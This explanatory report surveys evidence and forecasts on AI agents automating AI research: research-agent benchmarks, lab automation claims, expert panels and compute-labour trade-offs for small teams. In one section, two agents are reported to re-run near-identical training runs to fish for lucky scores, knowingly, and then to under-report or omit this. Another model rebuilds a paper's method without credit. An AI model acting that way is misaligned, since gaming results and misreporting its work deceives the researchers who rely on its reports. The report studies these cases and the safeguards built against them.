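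None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect had cut off internet access partly because agents in its earlier experiments seemed to stick too closely to other people's entries. It can't tell whether the lack of new ideas is a real limit of the agents or an effect of the contest. A separate test on image classification had a similar result. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable beat the record by training on shrunken images first, a trick it borrowed from elsewhere in the field. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on that record.

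Kimi K3's score matters most for small teams because the model is open-weight. It scored close to Claude Opus 5 and above every OpenAI model in the experiment. A team that loses access to the leading labs' models, or gets only a version that gives less help with AI development, could still use Kimi K3 as a fairly good research agent. However, Kimi K3 scored well below Fable 5, and the other open-weight models did much worse than Kimi K3.

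### Can agents discover a new method?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention directly. It gives an agent a problem that human researchers recently solved, withholds their solution, and checks whether the agent can find one as good. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) answer "Not yet".

The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique from early 2026 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper.

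On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method slowed training, and in the same amount of training time it achieved only 15%. The method also seems to have come from older techniques that the model already knew. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

These are the same two models that closed 36% and 82% of the gap in the optimiser speedrun, and they had more GPU-hours here, so a lack of compute probably didn't limit them. In the speedrun, an agent can improve through hundreds of small steps, and a program confirms each one, but in this task small steps did not lead to anything like SDPO.

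Both agents then inflated their results by re-running almost identical training runs until one got a lucky score, and their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Prime Intellect had seen earlier models exploit chance in similar ways, so it accepted a record only if the average of eight runs on fixed seeds beat a stricter threshold. With that rule in place, its monitor found no cheating in hundreds of checks. A team that relies on agents for research will need someone who can design such safeguards.

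Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but this helped less than one would expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. No model matched the paper's results, so the models struggled to implement ideas as well as to come up with them.

InnovationEval is a demanding test, and so far it is based on one paper. Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have come up with something equally good. A fairer comparison would be with a group of people attempting the same task without the paper. The test does show that an agent can't yet be relied on to produce a publishable method on demand.

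*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* compared agents with humans on work closer to ordinary research. It gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the human authors clearly rejected both resulting papers. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively to flaws in the design and were slow to abandon approaches that weren't working.

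The two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available to each, according to the trade publication R&D World. One stopped seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Two papers are a very small sample, but this is useful evidence that a larger budget would not have been enough, because the agents failed to find a use for the rest of the budget they had.

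FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, is broader. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), it sets 25 open research problems, including training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter should change. Agents get 12 hours, access to H100 chips, and a collection of papers and datasets. They don't see how the final result will be scored, so they must devise their own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them.

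Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average score of 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached what Synthetic Sciences calls high performance on any of the 25 problems. This test dates from November 2026 and includes the strongest public models, so the weak results in InnovationEval weren't only due to its use of last summer's models. However, twelve hours is short, given that Fable 5 made half its progress in the speedrun after the first day.

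### A test of research taste alone

All these tests measure two skills at once, choosing experiments and running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model being tested may only describe experiments and read the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

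For comparison, 24 experts worked through the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. The authors measure taste by how much compute a researcher saves:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs / compute the agent needs

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the agent took to reach that score. If the expert's best result took the full 40 hours and the agent reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

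Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is roughly equivalent to reaching the expert's final result in 17 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the difference was mostly the expert's pay.

The speed multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the quality of the final result, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Over ten months, the current rates imply a tenfold gain in speed and a gain of about 1.6 times in the result. Some of this difference is to be expected, because once an expert's progress has nearly levelled off, a slightly better score is equivalent to many hours of computing. Even so, agents have become much faster at matching a good researcher's result but only somewhat better at surpassing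 it. The flattening curve in METR's experiment shows the same pattern.

The agents did not invent anything here either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature for the ideas in 540 final submissions, and it found that all of them used, combined or modified existing techniques. The experts did not invent anything, as 20% of their submissions followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. So 40 hours on a single chip may be too little to expect inventions from anyone, and the lack of them is weaker evidence against the agents than it first appears.

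Agents seem to do much better when they have a clear score to work toward. On four of the tasks, they could not see the scoring method or the test examples and had to build their own. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the lower figure probably understates how well the agent would compare with experts who could not see it.

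Models have also been slow to improve at predicting an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments, a skill that should be central to research taste. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and the study's trend line reaches 90% of it in October 2030. A researcher who could predict results well would skip most experiments, so if this trend holds, agents will need a lot of compute for trial and error for years.

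When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on their tasks. That assumption is doubtful because the tasks are small, the scoring is quick and clean, and the problem is already chosen. TasteVal therefore does not test the ability to choose problems, which may well be the part of research taste that matters most at the frontier.

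### Why the labs report so much automation

Anthropic's own figures sound very different from Epoch AI's "Not yet". In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how far AI is building its own successors. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the headline figure, which was that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

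The two percentages count different things. If half the work on a project is coding and agents write 90% of the code, they do 45% of the work. But they lead none of it if a person still chooses every experiment and judges every result. Similarly, the agents in the study of unpublished papers did all of the engineering but failed at the research. Agents also did the engineering in Mirendil's training run, but the results were much better because an expert made the choices.

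Agents could also lead a quarter of a lab's work and still fail InnovationEval. A lab has plenty of work with a clear target, such as making a kernel faster or tuning a training recipe, and agents are good at this. Researchers can give agents these tasks, do the rest themselves and discard bad results. In InnovationEval, the agent works alone on a single hard problem for the whole project. The history of the speedrun suggests that a lab could gain a lot without any AI inventions, since shallow and moderate ideas supplied most of the 31-fold improvement.

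However, the 26% figure warrants some caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. It also measures agents' share of the work, not of the progress. If agents take the easy quarter of the work, the lab's results could still depend mainly on the rest. The rise from under 1% in six months is harder to dismiss, because a consistent bias in the ratings would have affected both figures.

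### Small budgets and small models

According to METR's figures, a small team does better paying an agent than a person for roughly the first few thousand dollars it spends on a problem. After that, spending more on the agent adds very little. A month of an expert's work at $150 an hour costs about $25,000 and would improve the speedrun code by about 10%, if the straight-line trend holds that far. Opus 4.8's improvement stalled at 1.5%. At TasteVal's prices, 32 agent runs cost as much as one expert, but many of those runs would find the same improvements.

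The limit applies to each problem separately, which helps a team starting from nothing. Building a model from scratch involves many modest problems that the team has not yet worked on, such as filtering the data, choosing settings and speeding up kernels, and an agent can make the easy improvements on each. The leading labs made most of theirs long ago, so this help is worth more to a team aiming at a fixed level than to one trying to pass the current frontier.

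The crossing point is also moving. Opus 4.8 was METR's best-performing model in July, and Fable 5 went twice as far in Prime Intellect's contest. Nobody has yet published an expenditure horizon for Fable 5 or its successors. Which agent does best also depends on how long the agents run. In the optimiser speedrun, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but behind it by the end. Bespoke Labs found that rankings changed with the time allowed in its test of 29 research tasks, too. A team that picks its agent from a short benchmark may pick the wrong one for a project of several weeks.

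Model size is a harder problem than running time. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, while Mirendil-Base has at least 800 times as many. Some ideas still work at larger sizes, such as Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the speedrun and that is now used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. Many others don't, which is why Magic tested every change at three sizes. Prime Intellect itself is not strongly convinced that methods from this sort of speedrun would work in real training.

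Some evidence suggests that ideas found by agents can work on larger models. Anthropic had agents look for ways to fix alignment failures, such as a model's tendency to deceive. The agents' best method for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That is a much smaller jump than the one from a speedrun to a frontier model, and the method was for post-training, so the result provides little evidence about pretraining recipes.

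The only sure way to tell whether an idea scales is to train a larger model, and agents do little to reduce that cost. For a $4 million final run like Magic's, one test at a tenth of the scale costs about $400,000, more than a thousand times the cost of an average Opus 5.5 run in TasteVal. A lab can afford to test dozens of its agents' ideas this way, while a small team may be able to afford only one or two. The small team therefore has to choose its ideas well, which is the skill agents have shown least.

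## What do experts and forecasting panels predict about automated AI research?

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI agents will learn to choose good experiments, and so about when AI research could run without people. Insiders at the leading labs give dates around 2028. The largest expert panel gives a median of 2050, but for a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms professionals in every desk job. Much of the gap comes from asking about different milestones, though forecasters also disagree about the timing itself. None of these forecasts gives a date for when a small team could match a frontier lab.

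### Company insiders

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided, so the prediction could come true even if no lab allowed it to.

Clark argues that big new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from routine engineering, in which researchers make part of a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Agents, in Clark's view, are already very good at much of this work. For example, Anthropic asks its models to make a small language model train faster on ordinary processors, and expects a person to need four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speed-up. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52x in April 2026. Clark concludes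 that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and so could keep improving itself even without creativity, though more slowly.

Some of the evidence Clark cites weakens his forecast. In April, the best agents scored 25% to 28% on a test of post-training small open-weight models, compared with 51% for the developers' own versions. Clark also thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas.

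In a livestream, OpenAI's chief executive announced the company's goals of having an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. That figure counts all the time agents run, including any time they spend on dead ends.

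Success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI has probably met its goal as defined, since the definition allows for human direction. But the company set and defined the goal and judged its own result, and an intern that meets the definition does not have to choose its own experiments.

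The second goal now has a deadline of March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In OpenAI's latest description, the automated researcher works under human supervision, which is a less demanding standard than Clark's.

OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards, according to Kahn. Pachocki also expects progress to depend increasingly on whether labs trust their ability to monitor their models.

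### Researchers at labs and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked open questions about how AI would change AI research and did not ask for a probability or a date.

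Most participants expected AI to become very good at coding first, then take on parts of research, and finally run whole research cycles. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Those at frontier labs mostly thought gradual improvement would be enough. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, although one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

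Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily generate many of both. A PhD student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas the most valuable ideas are exceptions.

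One lab researcher guessed that reaching a 40-hour time horizon would take five more doublings. Assuming a doubling about every four months, that would have taken 20 months, until spring 2027. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week in November 2026, roughly half a year earlier than the researcher guessed.

The 25 participants are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten participants came through personal connections or recommendations. Many of the 25 had worked on self-improving AI or written about it. The interviews are also more than a year old, so they are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view today.

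### Cotra's milestones

In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%.

A later post on Planned Obsolescence places this test on a longer scale with three milestones:

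- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** Progress would speed up if the people left.

The numbers below are invented to show how the definitions work. Suppose a lab makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI.

| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
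|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 31 | 30 |
| Full automation, as defined in January | 76 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 10 |

In the first row, AI raises the lab's output from 60 to 100 but still achieves nothing alone. Cotra thought the leading labs were probably still at this stage in 2026, and that research would stop within weeks if the labs had only AI agents. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Counting from 2026, those dates are roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031.

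Cotra had already withdrawn the January forecast for task length as much too conservative, but kept the chance of fully automated research in 2026 at 10%. In the post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explained that automating research would take a surprising amount of progress in judgement and creativity, and thought it much more likely to happen by 2029 or 2031 than in 2026.

In January, Cotra forecast AI's progress on a list of tasks. By August, AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than predicted, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecast, while progress in video and practical organisation was roughly on track. No AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra did not think the faster progress automatically justified a higher probability of full automation, partly because tasks that are easy to specify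 in a forecast also tend to be easier for AI.

### The forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

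The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions designed to find out whether panellists expect AI-driven research to lead to an explosion of capabilities.

The much-quoted dates of 2050 and 2047 come from a different survey, which the institute carried out in April and May 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, they are for artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a system must meet all of these conditions:

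- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

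These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Including it gives roughly

chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and a 20% chance by 2039. An expert with these median views would therefore think it more likely than not that AGI will still be missing in 2050.

The question is also about what the panel will think, which can differ from what is true. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed an earlier LEAP question with a similar problem.

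In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

### How much of the gap is real disagreement?

| Who | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated researcher that works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
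| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | The leading lab loses less than 25% of its speed without its technical staff | 10% by the end of 2026, much more likely by 2029 or 2031 |
| LEAP experts | AI on sale that outperforms professionals in every desk job | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

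Clark's date and the LEAP experts' are more than 20 years apart, but both could be right because an AI that designs better AI might not count as AGI under the panel's definition. It might not be better than a good lawyer or architect. It might cost more than five times as much as the people it replaces, which a lab might pay to get ahead of its rivals. A lab might also keep the system to itself, which would exclude it under the definition.

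Small changes in how powerful AI is defined can greatly change forecasts of when it will arrive. Cotra estimates that they can double or triple the median timeline of someone who expects it within a few years. When FutureSearch compared how forecasters had changed their AGI dates, it had to include people whose definitions only roughly matched.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests why "automated AI research" may have no single date. The essay imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements to existing methods and 200 explore new ones. Agents might take over most of the first group's work years before they can replace the second group. One forecaster could date automated research to the first stage and another to the second, even if both expected the same events.

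The panel's coding forecasts are easier to compare with other predictions, and the comparison does show real disagreement. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Reaching eight hours takes log₂(8/3.1), or about 1.4, more doublings. At 129 days per doubling, METR's recent trend, AI would reach eight hours around the end of October 2026. The superforecasters' median was more than a year later than that, and the experts' was more than three years later. The panellists must have expected the trend to slow sharply, or known less about it than people who follow it closely.

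The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters are usually fairly close, differing by two years on eight-hour tasks and three on AGI. Individual experts differ from one another much more than that. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters also disagree about what would happen after AI research is automated. Cotra expects parity to speed up progress so much that AI soon learns most other skills from far less data. On this view, if research is automated in about 2030, 2050 would be a very late date for AGI. A forecaster could still expect both dates if they thought that automation would speed up progress only a little, or that other occupations require data that labs cannot easily get.

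*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on a range of research tasks by 2027. They then estimated the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast. The question was designed to separate disagreement about the effects of such AI from disagreement about when it will arrive.

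Experts can also interpret the same facts differently. A July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, started from the fact that the labs already use AI throughout their research. Some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Who has been right so far?

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI only a 7% to 20% chance of reaching scores that it went on to reach on several benchmarks.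 They also gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred.

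| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
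| AI researchers, December 2024: an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem solved by about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and still underestimated progress on both benchmarks. He says this was because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he did not appreciate that, at low scores, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

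The panel's benchmark forecasts went out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Another LEAP survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, notes that many superforecasters had expected an early AI win to mean little. Many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sport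 and financial data, where fast access to data helps more than judgement.

Sceptics have also been wrong. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate software engineering. In 2025, he said that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks autonomously. About a year later, agents were writing nearly all the code for Mirendil's training run.

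Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median predictions with year-end results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. They were also close on two tests of software engineering and machine-learning research, but underestimated AI by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity benchmark. In the same survey, Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

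Lab leaders' predictions have tended to be too early. Todd finds that things they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of 12 well-known predictions, five had reached their deadlines by August, and only one had come true. The misses include a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude wrote that share of Anthropic's own code by September 2026, so the prediction was probably early even for a leading lab. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be less accurate than lab leaders' predictions in general.

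These records justify treating the panel's dates for coding as too late. They are less useful for judging its dates for research, because the biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. Nobody yet has a track record of forecasting whether AI can choose research directions. A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath could still be right that research judgement will take much longer.

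### Interests and inside information

People at frontier labs can try new models before the public does and watch how they perform in real research. One former lab researcher in the interviews said that insiders had seen how fast AI improved over several years and had heard confident arguments against further progress that proved false. This experience is valuable, but Clark says he reasons mainly from public information, so his 60% estimate draws little on it and outsiders can examine nearly all his evidence.

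Labs also have reason to exaggerate because, as sceptical participants told Field and colleagues, they need investors to believe in rapid progress. Researchers who already believe in it are more likely to join a lab, so agreement among staff is weaker evidence than it might seem. But Pachocki's call for a slowdown has no obvious commercial benefit for OpenAI, and the company published the limits of its research intern along with the achievement.

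Academics have the opposite incentives. In the interviews, a PhD student said that academics who talk about AI rapidly improving itself risk being derided as cranks, and a lab researcher had the impression that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. Decades of failed promises about AI also give them good reason to be sceptical, but neither group's views are based purely on the evidence.

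Todd's finding gives a rough way to correct for the labs' optimism. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's deadline of March 2028 was about 29 months away, so if the work took up to three times as long, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. Todd's finding comes from much shorter forecasts, so the later date is only a guess, but the range fits Cotra's view that full automation is much more likely within three or five years than in 2026. For an automated researcher that humans still supervise, 2028 to the early 2030s seems more reasonable than either OpenAI's deadline alone or the panel's date for AGI. Clark's version, with no human involvement, should take longer.

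### What the forecasts imply for small teams

Field and colleagues' questions did not mention small teams or the number of developers. Cotra's test applies to whichever company is in the lead, and OpenAI set its goals for itself. The LEAP dates for AGI would apply to anyone who could buy the system, but they don't predict who could build one.

Clark comes closest to a forecast for small teams. He expects a model to train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration below the frontier. Frontier models may take longer because they cost far more and many people work hard on them. If Clark is right, someone could demonstrate a fully automated fixed-level match by mid-2028, though possibly with a fairly weak model. Mirendil's run does not qualify as fully automated because a researcher directed it.

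Transformer describes a 2023 survey that asked about a smaller task. Almost 3,000 AI researchers estimated that AI might be able to download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without help as soon as 2028. Agents were already doing this on the test Clark cites in spring 2026, although not as well as the models' own developers.

Cotra's adequacy milestone may matter more to small teams than parity. Once AI reaches adequacy, it can make some progress without any experts, so a lack of expertise would slow a team down but not stop it. Even at parity, the leading lab could still have many excellent researchers who make its AI far more productive. Repeating what the labs did two years ago should also be easier than advancing the frontier, so agents may be adequate to match a fixed level of capability before Cotra's rough date of 2028.

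Whether small teams could use AI agents to match frontier labs depends on whether the labs let others use agents that speed up AI research. Of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected the labs to keep such models for internal use and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The most common reason given for expecting secrecy was that selling the model would help competitors. Another was that a lab short of compute would gain more by using it for research than for serving customers. Those who expected release pointed to the labs' need for revenue, and three participants thought that secrets would get out anyway as staff changed jobs or others made the same discoveries.

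Small teams would also have to pay for the agents. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agent work a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. A team of 20 working 250 days a year would spend more than $3 million a year at the median rate, or more than $35 million at the higher one. A company like Mirendil could afford that, but most groups without major investors could not, even before paying for a training run.

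## Can AI labour make up for a shortage of compute?

A small team needs compute both to run its AI agents and to test their ideas in experiments. If good reasoning can replace most of those experiments, a team with excellent agents and few chips could do much of the research that a lab now runs in its data centres. Otherwise, the agents will spend a lot of time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

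Nobody has measured this well. Most likely, agents can make up for a shortage of staff, but the team would still be behind by roughly as much as its compute falls short.

### How labs use their compute

The training run that produces a released model accounts for only a small part of a lab's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

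| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending. The experiments' share of computation is probably somewhat lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

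A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share could also be as low as 12% without its video model, whose training cost is very uncertain. These accounts are therefore weak evidence that followers can skip the experiments.

Agents are also taking a growing share of research compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). No lab publishes the share itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading lab with automated research uses 5% to 10% of its compute to run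 the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is about right, a team with just enough compute to run its agents would be unable to test most of their ideas.

### A formula for trading labour against compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is the amount of research a developer gets done in a year. L is labour, counting both people and agents, and K is compute for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. The exponent r sets how easily one can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution:

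σ = 1 / (1 − r)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer will use about σ% more compute per worker. When the elasticity σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1 − a).

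As an illustration with invented numbers, let a = 0.5 and give a lab one unit each of labour and compute. A small team has 1% of the lab's labour and 10% of its compute. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r = −1 and

- lab: Y = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/1) = 1
- team: Y = 1 / (0.5/0.01 + 0.5/0.1) = 1/55

The lab leads by 55 to 1. If both had unlimited AI labour, the labour term would disappear, leaving Y = 2K, so the lab's output would be 2 and the team's would be 0.2. The lead would fall to 10 to 1, which is the gap in compute. The team's output would rise 11-fold while the lab's would only double, because the team was much shorter of labour.

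If the elasticity is 2, then r = 0.5, and the team matches the lab's old output of 1 once it has about 2.8 units of labour, 280 times what it started with. But the lab can use agents too, and the result depends on what limits the number of agents each can use.

| Elasticity | Lab's lead at the start | Both multiply their labour by 100 | Both have labour in proportion to their compute |
|---|---|---|---|
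| 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 23 to 1 | 70 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The third column applies if agents still need experts to direct them, so that each developer's labour grows in proportion to its staff. The last column applies if agents work alone and the number a developer can run depends on its chips. The lead then equals the compute gap whatever the elasticity, because a developer with ten times as much of both labour and compute gets ten times as much done.

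The formula treats agents and people as interchangeable, which they aren't yet. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead divides research into tasks that agents can do and tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited agents, research output can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is now human labour alone, α is the share of tasks that agents can do and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61, taken from a model of automation across the whole economy. With that value, agents that can do half the tasks raise output to at most six times what the people could do alone. A team with 1% of a lab's staff could then do at most 6% of the research the lab did without agents. If agents can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times, and the same team could in principle overtake the lab's old output.

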